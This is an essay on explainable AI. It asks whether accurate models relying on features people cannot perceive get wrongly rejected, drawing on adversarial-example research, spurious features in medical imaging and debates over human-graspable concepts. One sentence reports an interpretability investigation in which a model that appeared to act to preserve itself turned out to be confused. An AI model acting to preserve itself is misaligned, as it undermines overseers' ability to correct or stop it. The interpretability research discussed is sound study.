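# AI systems that may be better than people but use features people cannot grasp, and what explanations can rule out

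## The worry about rejecting a better system, and the reply to it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to give people reasons for what learned systems do. A learned system, or model, is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by hand. Engineers give it thousands of cases with known answers, such as tissue samples that doctors have diagnosed, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match those answers. Nobody chooses the patterns it relies on, and people may have no name for them.

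*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) notes that some of these systems already diagnose and predict better than medical experts. Many people want an explanation of a system's recommendations before they trust it. They usually hope the explanation will let a doctor or a regulator tell a good system from a bad one. But if a system is better than its inspectors because it uses patterns they do not recognise, a correct explanation may look to them like proof that it is broken, and they may reject the system.

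### Two protein clusters

In a thought experiment that illustrates the worry, a model flags cancerous cells in microscope images of tissue using two clusters of protein. Taken alone, cluster A identifies cancer with an AUC of 0.99 and cluster B with an AUC of 0.989. B accompanies A in 99.9999% of the cancerous cells that the model correctly flags. To the human eye, B is big, black and ugly, but even the most skilled oncologist can hardly tell A from harmless clusters.

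*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review, defines AUC ("area under the curve") as the probability that a randomly chosen cancerous cell gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A coin toss would give 0.5. The gap between the clusters is therefore one pair of cells in a thousand. Suppose, for simplicity, that each cluster is either present or absent, and that each turns up in 990 of every 1,000 cancerous cells. If ties count as half, the AUC figures imply that A also turns up in 10 of every 1,000 healthy cells and B in 12. In a small study, an advantage of two healthy cells in a thousand could easily be luck, so we have to assume for the thought experiment that it is real.

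Suppose someone asks why the model flagged a particular cell, and the explanation is that A contributed 51% and B 49%. A doctor marks this as wrong, saying that B is obviously the dangerous one and should count for more. Engineers could adjust the model to give B more weight, but they would be accepting a few extra errors in exchange for an explanation that doctors find more comfortable.

The doctor's preference is some evidence, because requiring a model to make sense to experts can work as a kind of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting accidents of its data. But in this example A is the better marker, so the preference does harm. The harm here is tiny and, more importantly, known, whereas a hospital that turns down a model because its explanation looks odd will usually have no idea how much accuracy it is giving up. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an article on what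 people mean when they ask for interpretable models, warns that some arguments against opaque models would rule out anything that could equal or beat people at complex tasks, and that a demand for transparency sometimes reflects little more than an institution's prejudice against new methods.

### What the explanation describes

The two clusters are features, which are properties of the input or patterns inside the model that the model uses to reach its output. An explainer is a method that describes why the model gave its output. The 51/49 split is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output.

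*A Sea of Words* (2022) describes another explainer, Anchors, which looks for a short rule such that any input satisfying it will very probably get the same prediction. For one restaurant review, the rule was that four particular words were present. It applied to about 12% of cases, and in those cases the prediction was positive 97% of the time. ReX, a tool built by Hana Chockler of King's College London and colleagues, explains image classifiers. According to Chen's *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy* (2024), it feeds the model many slightly altered copies of an image, uses the results to estimate how responsible each pixel was for the classification, and keeps just enough of the most responsible pixels for the classification to stay the same. For a picture of a peacock, those pixels might show the tail.

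In this work, a feature's responsibility is 1/(1+*n*), where *n* is the number of other things that must change before the feature on its own makes the difference to the outcome. If either protein cluster alone is enough for the model to flag a cell, removing A changes nothing until B is removed too, so *n* is 1 and A's responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of B. An almost even split is therefore expected from the way the model combines the clusters. It doesn't show which cluster is the better sign of cancer, so a doctor would be wrong to read it as a ranking of medical importance.

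An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful. For the protein model, "51% A" is faithful but implausible, while a doctor would accept the false explanation "almost entirely B" because it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two properties. They imagined an explainer for a text model that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions because they learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though none of the highlights correctly describe what the model did. Plausibility is also independent of whether the model's answer is correct, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations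 with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit.

On Jacovi and Goldberg's view, then, people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also expected that no explainer would ever be perfectly faithful, since explanations simplify, and they asked for a way to measure how faithful an explanation is. Researchers still have not agreed on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that the existing tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results depending on the task and the model. But the worry about cluster A arises even when the explanation is perfectly faithful, because it concerns how the doctor reacts to a correct description.

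### Looking wrong and being impossible to grasp

One response to the thought experiment is that nothing in it is unexplainable. The model's makers can show which clusters it uses. They can also show that a model using A gives higher probabilities to cells that turn out to be cancerous, and that a model using B does so slightly less well. The only remaining objection is that some people find this explanation unattractive. A patient whose treatment depended on the choice would presumably want the more accurate model, whatever its features looked like.

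This seems right about the example, and it brings out a distinction that the example blurs, between explanations that look wrong and explanations that people cannot grasp. The doctor understands the claim that the model relies on A, and disagrees with the model. When people cannot grasp an explanation, they are in no position to agree or disagree. Suppose a model sets the most a bank should lend one customer, using terabytes of that customer's records and hundreds of billions of internal numbers that each play some part in the figure. A complete and correct account of that calculation exists, but no loan officer could follow it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives a strict standard for following a model, which is that a person could take the input and the model's numbers and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time.

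Erasmus and colleagues would say that the loan model is still explainable. They argue that a more complex explanation may be worse, or impossible for anyone to understand, but is still an explanation, and that many calls for "explainability" are really calls for explanations people can understand. In their terms, the loan model has an explanation, but not an understandable one. Pessimists expect this to get worse, because faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems until they are useless to us. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. That is a reason to keep trying, but it does not help the loan officer today.

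Cluster A falls somewhere between the two cases. An explainer can circle it for the doctor, but the doctor can barely see what distinguishes it from a harmless cluster. It is an unfamiliar feature, meaning one that people cannot currently perceive, name or follow, whether or not it is a good one. Evidence of A's track record might persuade the doctor to trust it, but would not enable the doctor to recognise it.

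### Sound and faulty systems

So far A has been a good marker by stipulation, but in practice somebody has to find out whether a feature is a good marker. A system is sound if the features it relies on keep predicting well where it will be used, and faulty otherwise.

An AUC of 0.99 does not show which of these the protein model is. The figure comes from cross-validation, in which engineers repeatedly hold back part of the data, train on the rest and test on the part they held back. Here no patient's samples were on both sides of the split, which guards against a model that has merely memorised patients, but not against a quirk that runs through the whole collection. Suppose A were the residue of a stain used in one laboratory, and that laboratory happened to handle most of the cancer cases. A would then be a spurious feature, meaning one that goes with the right answer in the data collected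 but has no stable connection to it. The AUC would still be 0.99, the explainer would still return 51%, and the doctor would still see the same harmless-looking cluster. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives a simpler example, in which basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of images and a classifier learns to label everything orange a basketball.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses neural networks that detected a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals. The explanations were faithful, but they displayed the markers in the same way as cloudy patches of lung. Only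 someone who knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for could tell which was a sign of disease.

To separate A from B, one could collect more data and compare cells that have only A with cells that have only B, but in the example only about one correctly flagged cancer cell in a million has one cluster without the other. Oh and Jin describe the same problem with the position of the patient's body in an X-ray. If position and disease go together in every population that anyone can test, a model that relies on position and a model that relies on disease produce identical test results. To tell the models apart, someone has to create a case in which position and disease do not go together, for instance by editing signs of disease into an image without changing the position, or find a ward where every patient lies the same way.

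### Four outcomes, two errors

After inspecting an explanation, a person accepts or rejects the system, which may be sound or faulty in either case.

| | The doctor accepts the model | The doctor rejects the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** (A really marks cancer) | The better judge goes into use | False alarm: patients lose the better judge |
| **Faulty** (A is residue from a stain) | Missed fault: the errors appear at the next hospital | The doctor has prevented harm |

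An explanation can lead people to judge a sound system faulty, which is a false alarm, or to judge a faulty system sound, which is a missed fault. The doctor objects to A for the same reason in both rows, but is right in only one of them.

The Carney Institute for Brain Science (2024) described work by one research group that includes examples of both rows. Published articles had claimed that a model could identify types of cancer mutation in images of tissue, which specialists cannot do by eye, and the group found that a model trained to diagnose cancer was taking a shortcut. In 2021 the same group had used explainers to show that another model detected cell death more accurately than people can. A sceptical pathologist could have objected to both claims on the grounds that experts cannot see what the model is said to detect.

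Some current methods come close to making the false alarm part of their design. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes to detect spurious reasoning by finding cases where a model relies on concepts irrelevant to the task, such as water in pictures of ships. This is safe enough for ships, since everyone knows what a ship is. But if the same rule were applied to cluster A and the doctor decided what was relevant, it would reject the better marker.

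People can miss a model's faults even when its features are familiar. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were given explanations of a model that predicted academic success from race and gender alone, although far more informative facts such as grades were available. Only a minority called the model unfair or biased, and adding uninformative material to the explanations made people less likely to notice the bias. Participants had not been told the crucial fact about the model, so the result applies to explanations that leave out what matters and is weaker evidence about how people would respond to a faithful and complete one.

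### What an explanation might have to rule out

Someone deciding whether to accept a system would like assurance against two errors: rejecting a system that is the better judge, and accepting one that is faulty. The question for any explanation is whether it can rule out each error. A hospital could avoid the first error by accepting every system, or the second by rejecting every system, but it is hard to keep both rare at once.

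One reply to the worry is that even though explanations cannot rule out that a rejected system was better, people can still investigate the failures they see. On this view, understanding why those failures happened gives people reasonable grounds for confidence in their judgement of the system. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described an investigation of this kind in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. His team found that a model that had seemed to be acting to preserve itself was just confused.

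## Accurate systems that use features people do not recognise

The protein model is fictional, and the worry it illustrates matters only if real systems get some of their accuracy from features that people do not recognise. The evidence that they do comes from experiments on ordinary image classifiers and from medical images, in which models detect facts about patients that specialists cannot see.

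### Why training finds such features

Training a classifier means minimising a quantity called the loss, which in the simplest case depends only on how well the classifier's outputs match the known answers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) observed that for such a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural a sign of an animal than any other pattern that predicts equally well.

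They set this out for a classifier that chooses between two answers, +1 and −1. Each feature *f* turns an input *x* into a number. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and gives the answer with the same sign as the total. If *y* is the correct answer and E stands for the average over all cases, a feature lowers the loss by *w* × E[*y* · *f*(*x*)]. That average is large when the feature tends to be positive for one answer and negative for the other. Nothing else about the feature appears in the formula, so it makes no difference whether anyone could see the feature, name it or say why it works.

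Many training methods also use regularisation that penalises complexity, as Rudin and Carlson explain in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019). But people may be unable to see a pattern even when it is simple.

### Four ways a feature can escape people

People miss some features because they cannot perceive them. This is nearly true of the doctor looking at cluster A, and of anyone looking at a photograph in which each pixel is very slightly too bright or too dark. Instruments can often help, since a computer can measure the difference and display it in colours people can tell apart.

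Sometimes people can perceive every part of a feature, but it has too many parts to follow. The bank's loan model is like this.

A feature can also be visible and fairly compact even though nobody has a concept for it yet. Chess players can see the whole board, but AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, seems to have used ideas that strong players had not formulated. If someone works out what such a feature is, other people may be able to learn it.

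Finally, some features may correspond to concepts that no human could ever learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that the algorithms that let neural networks handle new cases involve no such features. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that trying to explain networks by their internal mechanisms is hopeless without it. Their argument gives researchers a reason to assume the conjecture, but no evidence that it is true.

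A doctor who cannot understand an explanation will usually not know which of these difficulties is the cause, and a single feature may involve several of them.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model give a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that these alterations work because models rely on predictive patterns that people cannot see. Other researchers had tended to regard adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by too little training data or by the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions.

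They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and call it ρ-useful if the average in the formula above, E[*y* · *f*(*x*)], is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero. They then imagine an adversary who can change each input by a small amount δ and always picks the most damaging change. The feature is γ-robustly useful if the average is still at least γ after these changes, for some γ above zero. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

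Suppose a feature and the correct answer are each always +1 or −1, and they match in 90% of cases. The feature's usefulness is the average of their product, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an adversary can shift the feature by at most 0.1 towards the wrong answer, the average falls to 0.7 and the feature is robust. If the adversary can shift it by 2, the average falls to −1.2 and the feature points to the wrong answer. When the adversary can only make changes to the input that are too small for people to see, a non-robust feature is one that such a change can reverse.

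To test whether models learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They began with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and trained an ordinary classifier on it. For each training image, they picked a new class and altered the image imperceptibly until the classifier put it in that class. They then changed the label to match, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "frog". They trained a new classifier from scratch on these altered images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

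In one version of the experiment, they picked the new class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule that assigned dogs to the frog class, frogs to the horse class, and so on. They repeated both versions on a simplified form of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
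| Altered images, new labels picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels picked by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is lower than the one for random labels, but it is better evidence. A classifier that had learned from the visible content of those images would call every dog a frog and get almost every test image wrong. This one got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from the alterations that helps to classify ordinary images.

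Ilyas and colleagues also argued that as long as models rely on features like these, nobody should expect an explanation to be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. An explainer that produces tidy, recognisable pictures may do so by leaving out some of what the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues thought the problem had to be fixed during training, by building human preferences about features into the model.

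### Objections and revisions

The experiment drew replies within months. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the alterations contained faint traces of robust features. Goh trained a simple classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten features that provably withstand small changes. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test images, so robust features explain a fair part of that result. With the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh accepted that non-robust features probably explain most of the accuracy in that case.

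*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that this kind of learning does not require the alterations. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, then took the 18,768 training images it got wrong and labelled each with the classifier's wrong answer. A new classifier trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the test. Wallace argued that wrong answers carry information about the model that gave them, so the new classifier partly copies the old one.

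Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that copying features was what they had in mind, since a copy would score badly if the copied features did not predict well. Their example was a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs. It would call a horse on grass a frog, and a new model could learn the association from that mistake. This seems a fair answer, but anyone can see a green background, so a model can evidently learn from wrong labels without using anything invisible. The case for invisible features rests on the fixed-rule experiment, where the visible content would lead a model to the wrong answer.

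In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples whose alterations had to fool one classifier while leaving ten similarly trained classifiers unaffected. These examples fooled a freshly trained classifier 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for the usual kind. A new classifier trained on them under the fixed rule labelled 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% when Nakkiran used the usual alterations, and it gave 75.9% of the test images the label that the false rule prescribed. So some adversarial alterations exploit quirks of one model and contain no information about frogs or dogs.

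Nakkiran also thought the definition of a non-robust feature was empty, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their framework was looser than they would like. They added that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, never that all do.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind is. They first repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Then they trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points and measured how much each adversarial example changed the copies' combined output. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the difference between two real images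 from the two classes. When the attacker could change each colour value by at most 3 steps out of 255, about 40% of the successful examples scored below 0.1, which marks them as exploiting quirks of the one model. At 8 steps, only 0.2% did, so attacks of that size mostly manipulate patterns that independently trained models share.

Shared patterns might still be of little interest as features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a truly useful feature should help under several methods of training. They built one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. On each set they trained some networks with labels and others by methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy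 reached when the network was trained the same way on natural images. On one collection of images, non-robust features kept 65% of the accuracy under training with labels, but only 14% under one label-free method and 7% under another. Robust features kept at least 67% under every method. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one style of training.

The result suggests that these features are narrower than ears and tails. But training without labels does not particularly favour learning a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting the label. A low score may therefore mean that the method failed to learn the feature, which could still be a good predictor.

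*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offered an explanation that is harder to reconcile with the original one. In superposition, a network represents more features than its internal representation has dimensions. The features then overlap slightly, so activating one produces a weak false signal in others. An attacker can exploit this by nudging many unrelated features at once. If fifty features each overlap with "frog" by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the false frog signal is 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although each feature contributes only 0.01.

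In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with only 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial examples by training it on them, also reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not alter it to test its effects. They suggest that the relabelling experiment works because the alterations contain overlapping traces of useful patterns. If so, the noise that people see in an altered image could be a garbled version of ordinary features, produced by the way networks store them, rather than a hidden property of frogs.

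In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi tried to join the two accounts by giving a small network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, to stand for robust and non-robust features. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 faint features, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. The remaining features overlapped less because the network had fewer to store. This fits both theories, but Elimadi had made the strong features thirty times larger than the faint ones, so an attack of moderate size was bound to overwhelm the faint ones. No one yet knows whether the same thing happens in large classifiers.

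After seven years of argument, the basic finding has held up. Image classifiers learn from predictive signals that people cannot see, even when visible signals are available. Researchers still disagree about whether those signals belong to the objects or come from the way networks represent them. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show that a system relying on such signals would be reliable on images from other sources.

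### Sex in photographs of the retina

Medical images allow a more direct test, because researchers can train a model to predict a recorded fact that doctors cannot find in the image. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that predicted sex from such photographs with an AUC of 0.97.

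Later results were good but less impressive. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the figure. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model on about 176,000 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a review, gives the model's AUC as 0.93 and its accuracy as 86.5%, falling to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got an AUC of only 0.80 on a mixed population of clinic patients. Some of the signal evidently depends on who is photographed and how the photographs are collected, but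 much of it remains across datasets.

People have since identified some of the differences between men's and women's retinas. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work by the same group, which combined measurements that eye doctors already knew, such as the colour around the optic disc, the shape of the disc and the paths of blood vessels. A simple statistical model using these reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. On average, women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval disc, and one artery ran closer to the centre of vision. Each difference is visible once somebody measures it. Ophthalmologists seem to have had difficulty using these differences to tell sex partly because nobody had looked for them, and partly because each is too slight to be much use without the others.

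### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, using three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 people. They treated race as a social category, not a biological one. The AUCs were between 0.94 and 0.99, and those for Black patients stayed at 0.96 or above when models were tested on a collection from a different source. Models for other kinds of image, such as mammograms and chest scans, also did much better than chance.

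Gichoya and colleagues then tested ordinary explanations for how the models predicted race. Body-mass index, a measure of body size, predicted race with an AUC of only about 0.55. Breast density gave 0.54, and the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65, still far below the image models. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, where dense bone shows up, left the image models' AUC at about 0.95. However, a model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of 0.75, so disease may matter more than the result for diagnoses alone suggests.

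They also tried to locate the information within the image. Any image is a combination of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the overall shapes to fine ones that carry edges and texture. A low-pass filter keeps the broad patterns and removes the fine ones, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. The filter's diameter sets the cutoff between broad and fine.

With low-pass filtering, the models performed well until the filter diameter fell to about ten, when the images were severely blurred. With high-pass filtering, they performed well up to a diameter of 100. The radiologists on the team could not tell that some of these filtered images were X-rays.

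The researchers also could not locate the signal by dividing each X-ray into nine patches. No single patch was essential, and one patch was usually almost as good as the whole image. Performance was still better than chance when they shrank the image to four pixels by four. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80. Covering the regions that an explainer had marked as important also lowered it, but never below 0.67.

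Gichoya and colleagues doubted that the models were detecting differences in how hospitals took the images. The models had also performed well on images from other hospitals, and models trained on images from a single machine or site had still performed well. In two of the collections, all patients had gone through the same process in the same places.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) later found that this conclusion was premature. The settings used to take an X-ray do affect what models infer about race, and correcting for them also reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of diagnostic models to label sick patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others. A setting that changes the whole image could leave traces in every patch and in both broad and fine patterns, which would help explain why tests with filters and patches had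 not located the features the models used. Testing a model at a second hospital can reveal that it relies on an imaging practice specific to the first, but not that it relies on one both hospitals share.

An unfamiliar feature can therefore be partly ordinary. The known settings account for only part of the signal, and the rest may come from anatomy, other clinic practices, or both. The COVID-19 models that used the side markers on X-rays were a simpler case, because anyone who looked at the markers could recognise them.

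A diagnostic model that relied on exposure settings could fail when a hospital replaced its machines. As with the stain in the protein example, an explanation might not reveal the problem, because it could highlight the whole image rather than a specific part.

### Whether opaque models are really more accurate

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes that people must choose between accuracy and understanding. Rudin and Carlson maintain that almost all machine learning methods perform about equally well in many areas. Neural networks lead in computer vision, they say, but have no lasting advantage on most problems, and one can nearly always find an interpretable model that is just as accurate. If they are right, rejecting a sound model because it is opaque usually does little harm, since a hospital, for example, can use an equally good one that its doctors understand.

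Statistical theory provides some of the support for this. Suppose engineers choose a model from a limited set of *N* candidates, using *n* training cases. With probability at least 1 − *d*, the chosen model's error rate on new cases from the same source exceeds its error rate on the training cases by no more than √((log *N* + log(1/*d*)) / 2*n*). For a million candidates, 10,000 cases and *d* = 0.05, the limit is about 2.9 percentage points. Choosing from a small set of simple models therefore makes it unlikely that the training error will greatly understate the error on new cases. But the theorem does not guarantee that the set contains an accurate model, which depends on the kind of data.

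The objection is strongest for tables of facts that people chose because they mean something. Rudin and Carlson show a small decision tree that uses a person's age, number of earlier crimes and juvenile record to predict whether they will be arrested again within two years. They also show a points score for stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. In such cases people had found many of the useful features before training began, so there may be little left for an opaque model to discover.

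A single pixel means almost nothing, so with images the model has to find the features itself. In a rough comparison across the retina studies, models using named measurements reached an AUC of 0.78, while the best networks reached 0.93 and 0.97. Munk and colleagues' network, however, reached only 0.80 on more varied patients. Since the studies used different groups of people, the true gap could be large or very small. The gap was wider for race in chest X-rays, where named measurements reached 0.65 and networks more than 0.95. Rudin could fairly reply that these comparisons used measurements people happened to have, not the best interpretable image models anyone could build.

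CIFAR-10 offers another way to estimate how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier more interpretable. Adversarial training pushes a classifier away from non-robust features and, according to Gorton and Lewis, also makes it much easier to interpret. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 94.1% to 87.8%. People still cannot follow a robust classifier step by step, so this drop reflects the loss of only some of the features they cannot see, and full interpretability might lower accuracy further.

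The objection is weakest where nobody knows how to write a competing program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the examples of playing Go at a superhuman level and predicting how proteins fold. Rudin and Carlson's claim about "most problems" may well be true if one counts the predictions that banks, courts and hospitals make from tables, and it makes sense to try an interpretable model first for those. Analysing microscope images of cells is closer to computer vision, which they treat as an exception, and a hospital that rejected an opaque model for this task might have no equally accurate alternative.

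## Whether unfamiliar concepts are beyond people or only unlearned

A doctor who cannot see what a model detects in an image may only lack training, like a student who has not yet learned to read X-rays, or the feature may be beyond what people can grasp. If training is all that is missing, teaching could help the doctor recognise the feature, and the doctor would then either drop any objection to the model or make a better-informed one. If people cannot grasp the feature, they will have to decide about the model without ever understanding what it relies on.

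People can learn some features that were once unfamiliar. Researchers measured photographs of the retina and found several differences between men and women that anyone can check. People disagree about how widely this holds, especially for systems much better than any human at their task.

### What researchers expect of stronger models

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published a summary of the views of Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into the internal workings of neural networks. It included a rough curve of how easy models are to interpret as they become stronger. Very simple models are easy to interpret because there is little in them to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder because they lack the capacity to form good concepts and use muddled ones instead. Near human level the concepts become clear, because a model that does a task about as well as people tends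 to draw the same distinctions they do. Beyond human level, models become harder to interpret again because they find unfamiliar distinctions that work better than ours.

The curve is a conjecture, not a plot of measurements. If it is right, the worry about the doctor gets worse where models become most useful.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives more reason for hope. According to the hypothesis, most details of any part of the world don't affect things far away, and what does affect them fits into a short summary. For example, someone across the room from a balloon needs to know only its temperature, pressure and volume, not the position and speed of every molecule. If so, any system that has to make predictions will find the same summaries useful, and people and learned systems should arrive at many of the same concepts. This gives some reason to expect familiar concepts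 in a model that has to deal with the world in general. It gives less reason to expect them in a model that does one narrow job, because a protein cluster that matters only for diagnosing one cancer is not a summary that most other systems need.

Evidence that models converge on the same concepts is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on concepts that people may lack, reviews the debate. Huh and colleagues hypothesised that increasingly capable models tend towards one shared representation of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić then corrected the measurements for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, although the models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours. *Xeno-Interpretability* notes that models could also converge on a distinction that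 people lack. Something like this already happens with image classifiers, where independently trained networks share predictive patterns that people cannot see.

The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people could come to understand the algorithms that let networks handle new cases, so it is also about human abilities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. A model that copes with new cases must have captured some regularity in its data, and a regularity can always be stated more briefly than the data that contain it. A long table of a pendulum's positions, for example, reduces to one equation and a starting point. So the model should contain something compact that researchers can find. But they also observe that zipping a file makes it compact without obviously helping anyone understand it. Which explanation is best depends partly on the concepts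 its recipient already has.

Olah's curve and this principle are compatible, because the curve describes how strange a model's concepts look to people given their current concepts, while the principle concerns what people could eventually understand. Only a concept that people still couldn't understand after serious efforts to teach it would count against the principle, and even then the teaching might have been bad.

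### Counting properties and descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues take the pessimistic possibility most seriously. They study what they call xeno-representations, distinctions that a model represents and uses although no adequate human concept for them exists. They separate these from milder possibilities, such as that a system might be more capable than people, have different goals, or produce ideas that nobody would have thought of but that people understand once they hear them. None of these milder possibilities requires a concept that people are unable to form.

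They compare the number of possible distinctions inside a network with the number of possible descriptions to show that there is room for such things. At a given moment, the part of the network under study is in some state, which is a list of numbers, one for each unit. Let *Z* be the set of all possible states. A property, such as "the model is representing Paris", divides *Z* into the states that have it and those that do not. Each property therefore corresponds to a subset of *Z*, and the set of all properties is the power set of *Z*, the set of all its subsets.

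A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. One can list all such strings in order, starting with the shortest, so there are only as many descriptions as whole numbers. Georg Cantor proved that any set has more subsets than members. If *Z* is infinite, its subsets therefore outnumber the whole numbers. Each subset is a property, so there are then more properties than descriptions, and some properties have no description.

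This proof treats the numbers inside the network as having endless decimal places. Real computers store them to a fixed precision, so *Z* contains a finite number *N* of states and there are 2^*N* properties. Anyone with enough time could describe any property by listing its states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that for real networks the difficulty is how long the descriptions are.

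Even ten units that are each either on or off have 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, and so 2^1024 properties, counting every set of states as a property. Listing which states have a property takes 1,024 bits, one for each state. Fewer than one property in a thousand has a description shorter than 1,014 bits, because there are too few strings that short. So for nearly every property, no description is much shorter than the full list.

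But nearly every property is also a jumble of unrelated states that would be useless to any model, as Pierucci and colleagues say themselves. They reserve "representation" for internal structures that reliably track something and help determine what the model does, and they treat it as an empirical question whether trained models have representations that fall outside human concepts. Their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical.

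No working model can be an example of the infinite version of the argument, because a network computes everything from its stored numbers, and those numbers and the code that runs them are a finite description. Any feature the network computes therefore has a description no longer than that description plus a note of where to look. The finite version allows for features whose shortest description is enormous, and the bank's loan model may have such features, but the argument doesn't show that any model does.

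Describing a concept is also different from grasping it. A finite description can be too long to follow, as the loan model's is, and people can recognise smells and faces they cannot describe. Pierucci and colleagues mention that speakers of different languages vary sharply in how easily they can name smells, but it seems unlikely that their ability to smell varies as much. If people can learn a feature from examples, they may not need a short description of it.

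Pierucci and colleagues are more persuasive about why xeno-representations might have escaped notice. Researchers often look for a concept inside a network by training a probe, a small model that detects the concept from the network's internal activity. This requires examples already labelled with the concept. Even with methods that need no labels, researchers usually judge the results by whether people can name them. A long list of familiar concepts found inside models is therefore weak evidence that models contain little else. Pierucci and colleagues do expect the concepts in language models to overlap heavily with human ones, since these models learn mostly from human writing.

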